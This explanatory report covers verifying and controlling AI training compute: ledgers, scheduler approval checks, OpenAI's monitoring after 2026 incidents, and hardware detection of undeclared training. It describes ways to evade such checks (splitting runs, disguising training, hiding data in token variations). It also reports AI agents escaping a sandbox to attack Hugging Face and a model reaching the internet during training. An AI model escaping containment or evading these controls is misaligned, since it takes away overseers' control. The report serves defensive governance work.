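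A cluster of 20,000 chips provides 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month (720 hours). If the declared jobs add up to 13.6 million, 800,000 chip-hours (5.6%) are unaccounted for. At 1.26 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour, that could be enough for a training run of about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a sixth of M7's pretraining compute and ten times the 10²³ FLOP that the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use as one sign that a model is general-purpose.

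Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the same procedure for governments that want to check each other's data centres. The data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, an inspector verifies it, and the data centre then shows that the unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few for a violation. Scher and Thiergart warn that the last step is a "non-trivial argument", and not only because of the number of chip-hours left over.

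Declared jobs may use fewer chip-hours than teams report. If teams overstate their chip-hours by 5%, another 680,000 become available, nearly doubling the compute that could be hidden. The lab can look for this by rerunning short stretches of declared jobs from their saved checkpoints and comparing the time and the results. Hidden work may also be more efficient than the declared work. At 50% utilisation, the original 800,000 chip-hours could perform 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

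A lab can tolerate a leftover that is smaller than the smallest run it must detect. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP in one month, the leftover on this cluster has to be under 55%, which is easy to achieve. For 10²⁴ FLOP it has to be under 5.5%, and the example's leftover is slightly over that. Fine-tuning is harder to rule out because it typically takes less than 1% of pretraining compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For M7, 1% is 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.33% of the cluster's month. A cluster loses time to broken chips, maintenance and gaps between jobs, and it is hard to see how a lab could get the total below 0.33%.

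The lab can do better by breaking down the leftover chip-hours. Suppose maintenance records account for 500,000 of the 800,000, and power readings show that the chips were idle for another 200,000. The remaining 100,000 could have supplied about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is too little for a serious pretraining run but enough for two of those fine-tuning jobs.

A block of 1,100 chips that is unaccounted for all month is far more suspicious than the same number of chip-hours scattered across the cluster in ten-minute gaps. Short gaps could still hide a training run, though, because low-priority jobs can be built to save their work and resume whenever chips become free. A lab should also add up its unaccounted compute from month to month, since ten months like this one would leave room for 10²⁵ FLOP.

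Telling a busy chip from an idle one, or training from other work, requires hardware measurements. Recent experiments include *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). The second paper found that its monitor could miss hidden training if the data used to define normal work included mislabelled training.

None of this covers chips outside the cluster. Baker and colleagues treat it as a separate task to verify that nobody has hidden data centres or scattered groups of chips. For a lab, the equivalent of a hidden data centre is usually a rented cloud account, and the simplest check is to compare the list of monitored clusters with the company's invoices.

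### Runs split across accounts

A developer can also split a run into pieces small enough to escape notice. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the practice of breaking up bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. The developer might train in a series of jobs, each continuing from the last one's weights and possibly using a different cloud company, or run several jobs in parallel that periodically exchange updates. A developer could also disguise training as another kind of workload, for example by adding fake internet traffic so that it looks like a model answering users.

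Seferis and Fist's proposed detector works in two stages. It first checks each job's total operations, its operations per second, and the bandwidth between its machines. If all three are above set limits, it labels the job as training. If only one or two are, it labels the job as potential training, which is deliberately cautious. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, they suggest setting the limit for a single job at 10²⁴, because a run split into smaller jobs can still exceed the threshold in total.

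The detector then checks all of a customer's suspicious jobs over every possible time window. It adds up the jobs that ran one after another, the jobs that ran in parallel and exchanged a lot of data, and combinations of the two. If a group's total compute or speed is above the limit, the detector flags the customer for inspection.

Seferis and Fist set the speed limit so that a developer who stays below it would need at least three years to train a frontier model, by which time the model would be out of date. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, the limit is about 10¹⁸ operations per second, which a little over 1,000 of the example chips could reach at peak speed. Suppose a developer splits the run into pieces that each use 900 chips for 11 days, just under both the speed limit and the limit on total operations. The run would need about 117 pieces, which would take three and a half years one after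 another. Running them in parallel is faster, but the pieces then have to exchange updates, and that traffic can expose them if the bandwidth check has marked them as suspicious.

Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a training run can only add activity, so it never reduces the compute, speed or bandwidth the run needs. This is plausible, but they reasoned through scenarios and did not test the detector on real clusters. They note that public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training. The detector also needs cloud companies to identify their customers and share reports about them, which the companies only partly do.

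This detection method fails if the parallel pieces of a run can train almost independently. Researchers have already cut communication between sites by a factor of about 500, though only for small models on four servers with eight chips each. Another approach is to train the experts of a mixture-of-experts model separately and combine them at the end. Nobody had shown that this works at frontier scale when Seferis and Fist wrote their paper, and they suggest that checks inside the hardware might become necessary if it does.

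The detector needs changes to work inside a lab. It groups jobs by customer, but a lab is a single customer whose ordinary work exceeds every limit, so the detector would flag the whole company every day. The lab would have to group jobs by checkpoint and by the data they exchange. It can see both directly, which a cloud company often can't.

### The dispute over compute triggers

*The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for training thresholds to be effective. Advanced models must need large, monitored clusters, and developers must not be able to train dangerous models below the threshold. Critics of compute triggers mostly argue that the second condition is failing.

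The simplest reason a fixed compute threshold goes out of date is that algorithms improve. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted".

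Developers can also stay under a compute threshold through distillation, in which they train a small model on the outputs of a large one and get much of its ability for far less compute. The original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the amended version dropped the provision, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports. The EU's guidelines do count the larger model's compute when classifying a distilled one, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

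Developers can also improve a model after training by letting it use more compute to answer each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests, using illustrative rather than measured figures, that an ability which takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ if the model can reason at length or make many attempts. None of the existing legal regimes covered in the paper imposes duties based on the compute used to answer questions.

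The defence of compute triggers is mostly practical. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability but considers it the most suitable criterion at present, because providers can estimate it fairly easily. Labs also have the figure before a run begins, when there is no model to test yet. The EU doesn't treat the number as final, since a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

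A compute threshold seems basically right to me as a first filter for large runs, and the obvious fix is to keep it up to date.

The EU has been slow to update its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass it and that the Commission had not committed to changing it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The threshold may therefore soon catch many ordinary models while missing small ones that better algorithms have made dangerous.

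There is little agreement on what the threshold should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which give thresholds. These four would ban training above levels that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. One of them would also regulate any training above 10²² FLOP and set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which addresses part of the objection that fine-tuning takes little compute.

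A lab could adopt 10²² as its own alert level, but it would get many alerts. That much compute is about 7,900 chip-hours, or 330 chips for a day, and the 20,000-chip cluster could run more than 1,700 such jobs in a month. Reviewers would need another way to choose which jobs to examine, such as by the model a job starts from and the data it reads.

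## Refusing to start a training run that has no approval

A compute ledger can warn a lab that a run is about to cross a threshold, but somebody still has to act on the warning. The lab can instead build the check into the scheduler, so that a training job doesn't start without a valid approval record. Common schedulers already let administrators add such rules. The design described here combines those features with hashes and digital signatures, which are equally common. OpenAI has described some of its checks on research work, many of which it introduced after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

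### What an approval record contains

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and EU law, has a loose equivalent of an approval record. OpenAI may approve a model for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable. It then documents why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. People can work from a document like this, but a scheduler needs the decision as fields it can compare with a job.

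Here is what a record might contain for the reinforcement learning run of M7, the invented model from the compute ledger:

| Field | Entry for this run |
|---|---|
| Run identifier | M7-RL, which every job in the run must carry |
| Parent hash | Hash of M7's last pretraining checkpoint |
| Model hashes | Empty at first, with one added for each checkpoint the run saves |
| Configuration hash | Hash of the reviewed settings, data list and code version |
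| Compute ceiling | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2.4 million chip-hours |
| Tools | Code execution in sandbox version 12 |
| Network access | None |
| Approvers | Two named reviewers from outside the M7 team |
| Expiry | 30 days after signing, or sooner if someone finds a flaw in the sandbox |
| Signature | One from each approver |

The new model doesn't exist when the reviewers sign, so they can't include its hash. The training software has to add each checkpoint's hash to a separate list when it saves the checkpoint, because changing the signed part would invalidate the signatures. The lab also needs this list for restarts. A job that resumes after a crash loads the run's own latest checkpoint, so the check should accept either the approved parent or any checkpoint saved under the same record.

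The configuration hash should cover the settings that affect what the model learns, such as the training data and the software that scores its answers. It should leave out details like the log folder, so that changing them doesn't require a new approval.

A scheduler can't measure FLOP, but it can track how many chips a job uses and for how long. At 35% utilisation, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 2.4 million chip-hours on the example chip. If the team raised utilisation to 50%, the same chip-hours would produce 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The lab therefore needs the chip-hour limit to decide whether a job can start, and the ledger to see how many FLOP the run has used.

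Each approver signs the record with a private key, a secret number that ideally never leaves a device the approver holds. Signing software computes the signature from the key and a hash of the record. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has changed the record since. If an engineer edits the ceiling from 3 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁴, the check fails. A valid signature doesn't show that the review was any good, and if the training team can use the approvers' keys, it can approve its own runs.

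### From submission to launch

Suppose an engineer submits the first job of the run with "M7-RL" in its comment field, on a cluster that uses Slurm, an open-source scheduler common on supercomputers and AI clusters. *Job Submit Plugin API*, from Slurm's developer, SchedMD, explains how to write plugins that handle job requests. Slurm comes with sample plugins, including one that logs requests and one that runs a script in the programming language Lua.

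According to Fastone's *Job Submission Lua Plugin*, a vendor's guide, the plugin runs on the head node, the machine that manages the cluster. It does so after the user submits a job and before the job enters the queue. It can change the request or check whether the job is allowed to run. For M7-RL it would take these steps:

1. Fetch the approval record and verify both signatures against a list of approvers' public keys, which the M7 team can't edit.
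2. Check that the record hasn't expired and that nobody has withdrawn it.
3. Compare the job's parent hash, configuration hash, tools and network access with the record.
4. Check that the job fits within what is left of the compute ceiling.
5. Admit the job, hold it for review or refuse it.

The compute check is a sum:

*chip-hours used + chip-hours reserved + (chips requested × time limit) ≤ ceiling*

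The first job requests 10,000 chips for 120 hours, or 1.2 million chip-hours, and the plugin admits it. It crashes after 60 hours, having used 600,000 chip-hours. The second job requests another 1.2 million and runs to its limit, bringing the total to 1.8 million. The third requests 800,000, which would take the run to 2.6 million and over its ceiling, so the plugin refuses it. The engineer can resubmit the job with a limit of 60 hours or ask the reviewers for a higher ceiling. The plugin counts reserved chip-hours as well as used ones because otherwise two jobs submitted a minute apart could both be admitted against the same remaining budget.

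Slurm normally ends a job that reaches its time limit, so the ceiling also applies during the run. The lab also has to put the check in the separate function that Fastone's guide lists for changes to existing jobs. Otherwise someone could submit a small job and enlarge it while it waited in the queue.

If reviewers have received a request but not yet signed it, the lab may want the job to wait. In *Make a job pending in the plugin*, a post on Slurm's user mailing list, Jin (2024) described a plugin that returned the code for "pending", but Slurm rejected the job. Someone replied that a job can probably be pending only after Slurm has accepted it. The plugin could instead accept the job and move it to a partition (a group of machines with its own queue) that takes jobs but never starts them. After the reviewers sign, an administrator moves the job to a working partition, which triggers the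 check again.

The plugin compares only the hashes that the engineer declared. The head node handles every job on the cluster, so it can't also hash several terabytes of weights. An engineer could therefore copy the approved parent's hash into the request and load a different model. To prevent this, the lab can have Slurm run a script on each machine just before the job starts. The script hashes the actual files and stops the job if the hashes don't match the declared ones.

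SchedMD's *cli_filter Plugin API* covers another type of plugin, which runs in the user's own command-line tools before and after submission. It is useful for telling an engineer that the run identifier is missing, but users control those tools and could avoid the check. The plugin on the head node is harder to avoid. However, according to Slurm's documentation page *job_submit_plugins.shtml*, the Lua plugin runs only one script, job_submit.lua. Anyone who can edit that file can remove the check, so the lab should treat changes to it as seriously as changes to an approval.

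Many labs and cloud companies also use Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines. Its equivalent is the admission webhook, which sends each request to create or change a job to a service that the lab runs. The service accepts or rejects the request. Some webhooks can also alter it, for example by marking the job as suspended until a reviewer releases it. Administrators can set Kubernetes to reject the request ("Fail") or let it through ("Ignore") if the service doesn't answer. A lab might choose "Ignore" so that a faulty server doesn't halt all research, but unapproved runs could then start during any outage. An emergency override that somebody has to request and justify is a better way to keep urgent work going.

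### Exempting small experiments

Researchers run thousands of small jobs. Requiring two signatures for each one would soon either stall research or make reviewers careless, so a lab will almost certainly exempt some jobs.

Suppose the lab exempts any job that uses up to 64 chips for up to 24 hours. That is at most 1,536 chip-hours, or about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. In a hypothetical month on the 20,000-chip cluster, 9,000 of the 9,400 jobs are exempt, but they use only 1.4 million of the 13.6 million declared chip-hours. The launch check then covers about 90% of the declared compute and only 4% of the jobs.

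The exempt jobs still add up to 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for 29 fine-tuning runs that each use 1% of M7's pretraining compute. Someone could split one of those runs into about 31 exempt jobs and finish it in a month. The lab can make this harder by limiting the total exempt compute for each parent model. If the limit is 10²² FLOP, the plugin admits five full-size exempt jobs that start from M7 or its descendants, and the sixth needs approval.

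Random checks help too. If reviewers examine 5% of exempt jobs, the chance that they pick at least one of the 31 pieces is:

*1 − 0.95³¹ ≈ 80%*

The reviewers would have only a 5% chance of picking a harmful experiment that fits into a single job, and they would still have to recognise it as harmful. This is a serious gap because fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take very little compute. Size alone is therefore a poor basis for an exemption. It would be safer to require approval for any job that starts from a frontier model and gives it tools or network access, even if the job runs on eight chips for an hour.

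OpenAI's monitoring had a gap of this sort. According to its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs because it considered them the riskiest. It had not monitored all the other training and inference (running a model to produce answers) that involved tools. The post doesn't state whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in the unmonitored group. OpenAI widened its coverage afterwards.

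### Drift inside an approved run

Engineers usually change a long run while it is in progress. They lower the learning rate (how far each step changes the weights) when training becomes unstable, replace a faulty scoring program, or add tasks. After a few weeks, this configuration drift may leave the run different from what the reviewers saw, even if their approval was sound.

A configuration hash can reveal that something has changed, but not what. The lab should therefore keep the full reviewed configuration and compare it with the running one, setting by setting, at every restart and at regular intervals in between. Each setting needs a rule. On the sixth day of M7's run, the comparison might look like this:

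| Setting | Reviewed | Running | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 9,600 | None, as this can vary |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000008 | None, as this is within the approved range |
| Training tasks | 40 sets | 41 sets, with a new one on software exploits | New review |
| Network access | None | Access to a server for software packages | Pause the run |

The comparison has to use the contents of files, not just their names. If the configuration tells the training software to read tasks from a folder called "latest", an engineer can replace everything in the folder without changing the configuration. Reinforcement learning is especially prone to this because teams often fix and add tasks during a run. Hashing each set of tasks solves the problem, as long as the machines calculate the hashes when they load the data.

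The baseline has to remain the version that the reviewers approved, as it does for a long series of small model updates. If engineers could raise the compute ceiling by 10% at each restart without a new review, five restarts would take it from 3 × 10²⁴ to 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A run can match its approved configuration and still do something the reviewers didn't allow. On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI got limited internet access despite the company's network isolation. It did this through a mistake in the set-up of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家. A configuration check could have found "no network access" in both the approved and actual configurations. OpenAI's monitoring of the run flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according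 to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

### OpenAI's workload reviews after July 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began refusing some research work by default. It paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to execute code "fairly quickly", then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes.

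This was a manual launch check. OpenAI doesn't say how many workloads it reviewed or rejected, who decided, or whether a workload had to be cleared again after a change. If it didn't have to be, a workload cleared in August could be quite different by October.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and put its largest planned frontier run on hold. Separately, it was concerned that another model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. On 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and safety and alignment work had priority.

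The new monitoring rule requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. For Astra, the requirement has covered all inference with tools since 7 August. The rule can be hard to apply during training, because a model might reach Sol's level partway through the run. A lab could avoid this problem by monitoring from the start any run that might reach that level.

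Small detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who must pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A run could therefore continue for an hour, a long time for an AI agent, after the first sign of trouble.

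OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Headlines such as Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026) omit the comparison to inference, so they are easy to misread as meaning 20% of all compute. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, a 100-billion-parameter model used 8 × 10²³ FLOP to generate text and 6 × 10²³ to train on some of it. Monitoring the generation at 20% would add 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 11% of the run. The real share could be quite different, because OpenAI reports that monitoring overhead varies substantially between workloads.

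OpenAI has extended these controls since August. By late October, according to Business Today, it was monitoring all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations. It also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is encouraging, but OpenAI built the expanded system after the attack and already knew what it needed to catch. The September breach is better evidence because it was not a staged test.

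In November, OpenAI described a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. IT之家 reports that it works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, states that work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

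Nearly all of this is OpenAI's own account. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) covered the August announcement from a company briefing, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* repeats the details of the post. Fortune called it the first time that OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety. No independent source seems to have confirmed the pauses, the workload reviews or the 20% figure. Even power readings from OpenAI's clusters might not show whether a pause happened, because the company could have used the chips for other work, so an outsider would need the job records.

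### Safety cases before reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, proposes a stricter rule that calls for structured safety documentation before a lab continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls safety cases "aspirational" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

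A safety case is harder to write for training than for deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A lab can test a finished model before deploying it, but before continuing training it has to argue about a model that doesn't exist yet, so the case has to rest mostly on the sandbox, the monitoring and how earlier checkpoints behaved.

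*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a Chinese news report, describes OpenAI's proposed process. The documentation covers alignment training, sandboxing and live monitoring. Someone other than its author then looks for holes in the argument and writes a "dissent report", to which the training team must respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically, whereas in August OpenAI had expected people to pause it.

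The process would fit well with signed approval records. Each leader's approval could be a required signature, so a job could not launch if any leader withheld theirs. The guidelines also call for a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case. A lab can do this quickly only if it knows which runs rely on the faulty part. For example, if every approval record names its sandbox version, the lab can find the approvals that list a faulty version, withdraw them and stop the jobs that depend on them.

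The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the proposed guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They also leave out pretraining. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wasn't sure that safety cases would be enough, but thought that full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead of where we are today".

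卜 reported that OpenAI was already applying the guidelines internally. On 18 November OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases, a statement of company policy that no outside party has confirmed so far. The September guidelines would give auditors enough access to verify a safety case's contents, but an auditor who sees only completed cases won't find a run that never had one. To find such runs, the auditor would have to compare the list of cases with the list of jobs the cluster ran.

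## Spotting undeclared training from hardware signals

A launch check relies on what an engineer declares about a job, so an engineer could declare an evaluation and then fine-tune a model, or train inside a long reservation. To catch this, a lab can measure what the chips, cables and power supplies do while the job runs. Training leaves physical traces even when the job is mislabeled, although other work can leave similar ones.

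### What training looks like from outside the job

Large-scale training repeats one cycle for weeks. Thousands of chips each process part of a batch, exchange their results, update the weights and start on the next batch. They stay in step because none can continue until the exchange finishes. When an Nvidia H100 chip stops computing to communicate, its power draw falls by 80% within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for power supplies that smooth out such swings. For 10,000 chips that draw 700 watts each at full load, power drops by 5.6 megawatts, then rises just as suddenly. At the largest sites the swings can reach hundreds of megawatts, according to *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026).

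The exchange produces heavy all-to-all network traffic, in which every chip sends data to and receives data from the rest of its group, in the same pattern at every step. Average utilisation stays about the same day and night. The job also writes checkpoints at regular intervals. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a checkpoint that the software can resume from takes up about 1.2 terabytes, because it holds each parameter and two running averages for it. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that the chips may all wait while the software saves the checkpoint, which causes another dip in power.

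Serving a model to users produces different hardware signals from training. Requests join and leave the batch at any moment, so the power draw has no regular cycle, and the load rises and falls with users' daily activity. Chips exchange data mainly within the group that holds one copy of the model. The servers read the weights when they start and write very little back to storage.

Reinforcement learning mixes inference with training. In the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model, generating answers took 57% of the FLOP and training on them took the rest. If the lab uses separate chips for each, one group looks like a serving cluster and the other like a training run. Unlike a real serving cluster, the generating chips regularly receive a full set of new weights and have no customers. If the same chips do both jobs, they alternate between long, irregular stretches of generation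 and bursts of training.

Operators may also smooth out the power swings for innocent reasons, to protect the grid and their own equipment. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a program that draws up to 800 watts to fill the pauses and removed the training pulses completely. A lab that uses software like this can't rely on power swings to detect training and has to check network traffic or other chip readings as well.

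### Scheduler rules and classifiers

The weakest detection method uses only scheduler metadata, such as a job's owner, size, length and declared purpose. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests that cloud companies could roughly classify workloads from data they already hold for billing, and could ask customers to declare their workloads for comparison. A lab might flag any declared evaluation that holds more than 256 chips for over a day, or any user whose exempt jobs run back to back for a week. Such rules take almost no resources to run, and the owner of a flagged job can see which rule it broke, but they miss any job that stays within the normal size for its label.

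Researchers record chip readings, such as power draw and memory use, from many jobs whose type they know. They then train a classifier to recognise each type of job from those readings.

Early work aimed to help operators run clusters efficiently. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) used one minute of readings from each chip to predict which of 26 neural network designs it was running. Their best random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was right 93.0% of the time on readings from the middle of a job. On the first minute, their random forests were right only about 83% of the time, perhaps because most jobs begin by loading data. Every job in the dataset was a training job, so the experiment could not show whether a classifier can tell training from serving.

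In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of the counters built into Nvidia's chips once a second and trained a random forest on the readings to separate training from everything else. Some of its most useful inputs concern energy. Training on a token takes three times as much computation as a forward pass alone, so someone hiding a training run can spread the extra energy use over time but can't avoid it.

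In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 instead of using the chip's own counters, which an operator could forge. They recorded 17 language models during training and inference, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The clearest sign of training was the weight update at the end of each step, when the chip mostly waits for its memory and draws less power.

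Both studies trained a classifier on examples of training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson instead fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work, so it flags anything unfamiliar. When he hid 188 short training episodes between stretches of declared inference, the detector caught all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham measure power with a single meter for the whole facility. Their program looks for the training cycle, which repeats about once a second, and tracks it as faults and temperature changes speed it up or slow it down.

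| Study | Data | What the detector distinguishes | Result without disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 3,430 training jobs | 26 neural network designs | Up to 93.0% accuracy |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip | Training or anything else | 98.2% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings from one chip | Training, inference or non-AI work | 97% accuracy on unfamiliar models |
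| *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* | 23.4 hours of recordings from one chip | Declared or undeclared work | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours |
| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Simulated power readings | A dominant training run or inference | At least 96% of runs detected, with 1% false alarms |

These results come from conditions much simpler than a lab's. Kimpson used one small model with 168 million parameters. The facility study has no measurements from a real data centre, and other loads with a similar rhythm can set off its detector. The detector searches for 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second. Unless the lab extended that range, it could miss the main cycle of the 30-day run described earlier, which took 10.4 seconds per step. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp include reinforcement learning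 among their training runs.

Accuracy also falls when someone disguises the training. The hardest case for Gargiulo and Kulp was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. When they mixed it with ordinary inference, a detector trained on other disguises caught it 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule that looked for the brief dip in power during the weight update raised this to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 43–87% of unfamiliar attacks designed by someone who knew how it worked.

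Gargiulo and Kulp's strategies for disguising training slowed it by 28–69%, and the strongest strategy against the facility meter needed 93–267% more compute to reach the same result in small-scale tests. This could deter a state that needs months on a huge cluster. It would matter much less to an employee whose fine-tuning job takes 1% of a model's pretraining compute, because even a 69% slowdown would only raise the job's chip time to about 3% of the pretraining run's.

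### Fingerprinting what enters and leaves a cluster

A lab or an inspector can also check a cluster's inputs and outputs. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that sits on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. It would work like this:

1. The device rewrites the parts of each data packet in which the operator could hide a message, such as unused header fields, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule.
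2. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the operator keeps the contents themselves.
3. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching contents to a secure facility.
4. The facility checks the contents against the hashes and reruns the declared computation to see whether those inputs produce those outputs.

The operator can't alter the contents afterwards because they would no longer match the hash. The inspector doesn't need to check every record. By the same calculation as for random checks of exempt jobs, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1% are false. But if one huge file transfer accounts for only one record in a million, 3,200 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding it. It would make sense to check the largest transfers first and sample the rest.

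Nobody has built the full device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. They also identify a serious leak. An operator could hide about 0.1 bits of data per token in the slight variations that occur in a model's answers for technical reasons. On 200,000 chips that each write 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

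The bigger problem for a lab is that the device is meant to stop results from leaving the data centre, and an unreviewed model that staff use inside it never leaves. The lab could apply the idea on a smaller scale by recording all traffic between each research cluster and the company's shared storage, and checking which declared job produced each large file.

### Re-running declared work

The strongest evidence comes from repeating part of the work. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how an inspector could do this for training. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every run, including its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. An inspector would then choose some chips at random and ask which transcript each snapshot came from. The inspector could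 check the answer by retraining a short stretch of the run from the transcript and seeing whether it produces the snapshot. A snapshot that matches no transcript is evidence of an undeclared run.

The number of chips to inspect depends on the size of the run the inspector wants to find. If a hidden run uses 1,000 chips of a 20,000-chip cluster and the inspector picks 60 at random, the chance of including at least one from the hidden run is about 95%. For a fine-tuning job on 64 chips, the chance is about 17%. Shavit says the framework doesn't apply to small-scale training.

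Rerunning also works without snapshots. Suppose an engineer declares an evaluation that used 300 chip-hours. If the lab repeats it on the same kind of chips and it finishes in 100, the engineer has to explain the other 200. Baker and colleagues suggest combining this method with power meters, so that inspectors can check whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity. This whole-cluster accounting gives only an upper limit on hidden compute. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) shows how to calculate that limit from a power reading. The limit is much tighter when the inspector can rerun the declared work.

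The comparison is hard because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips or with a different batch size. To reproduce a result exactly, the lab has to record both. Someone could also write code or choose data that passes a partial rerun while hiding other work. Baker and colleagues list tests for such code or data among the unsolved problems.

### Why most alarms will be false

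Undeclared training is presumably rare, so even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent jobs. Suppose a large lab runs 100,000 jobs a week and 10 of them are undeclared training. Its detector catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

*real alarms: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10*

*false alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000*

Only about one flagged job in 100 is undeclared training. If each flagged job takes half an hour to review, the lab needs around 13 full-time reviewers, who will probably get used to finding nothing.

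Published accuracy figures make this easy to miss because so many of the test runs are training. In Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, 867 of the 1,404 runs were training, and 97% of the runs the classifier labeled as training were training. At the experiment's false-alarm rate of 3.06%, the lab's week would produce about 3,060 false alarms along with the 10 real ones, so only 0.3% of the alarms would be correct.

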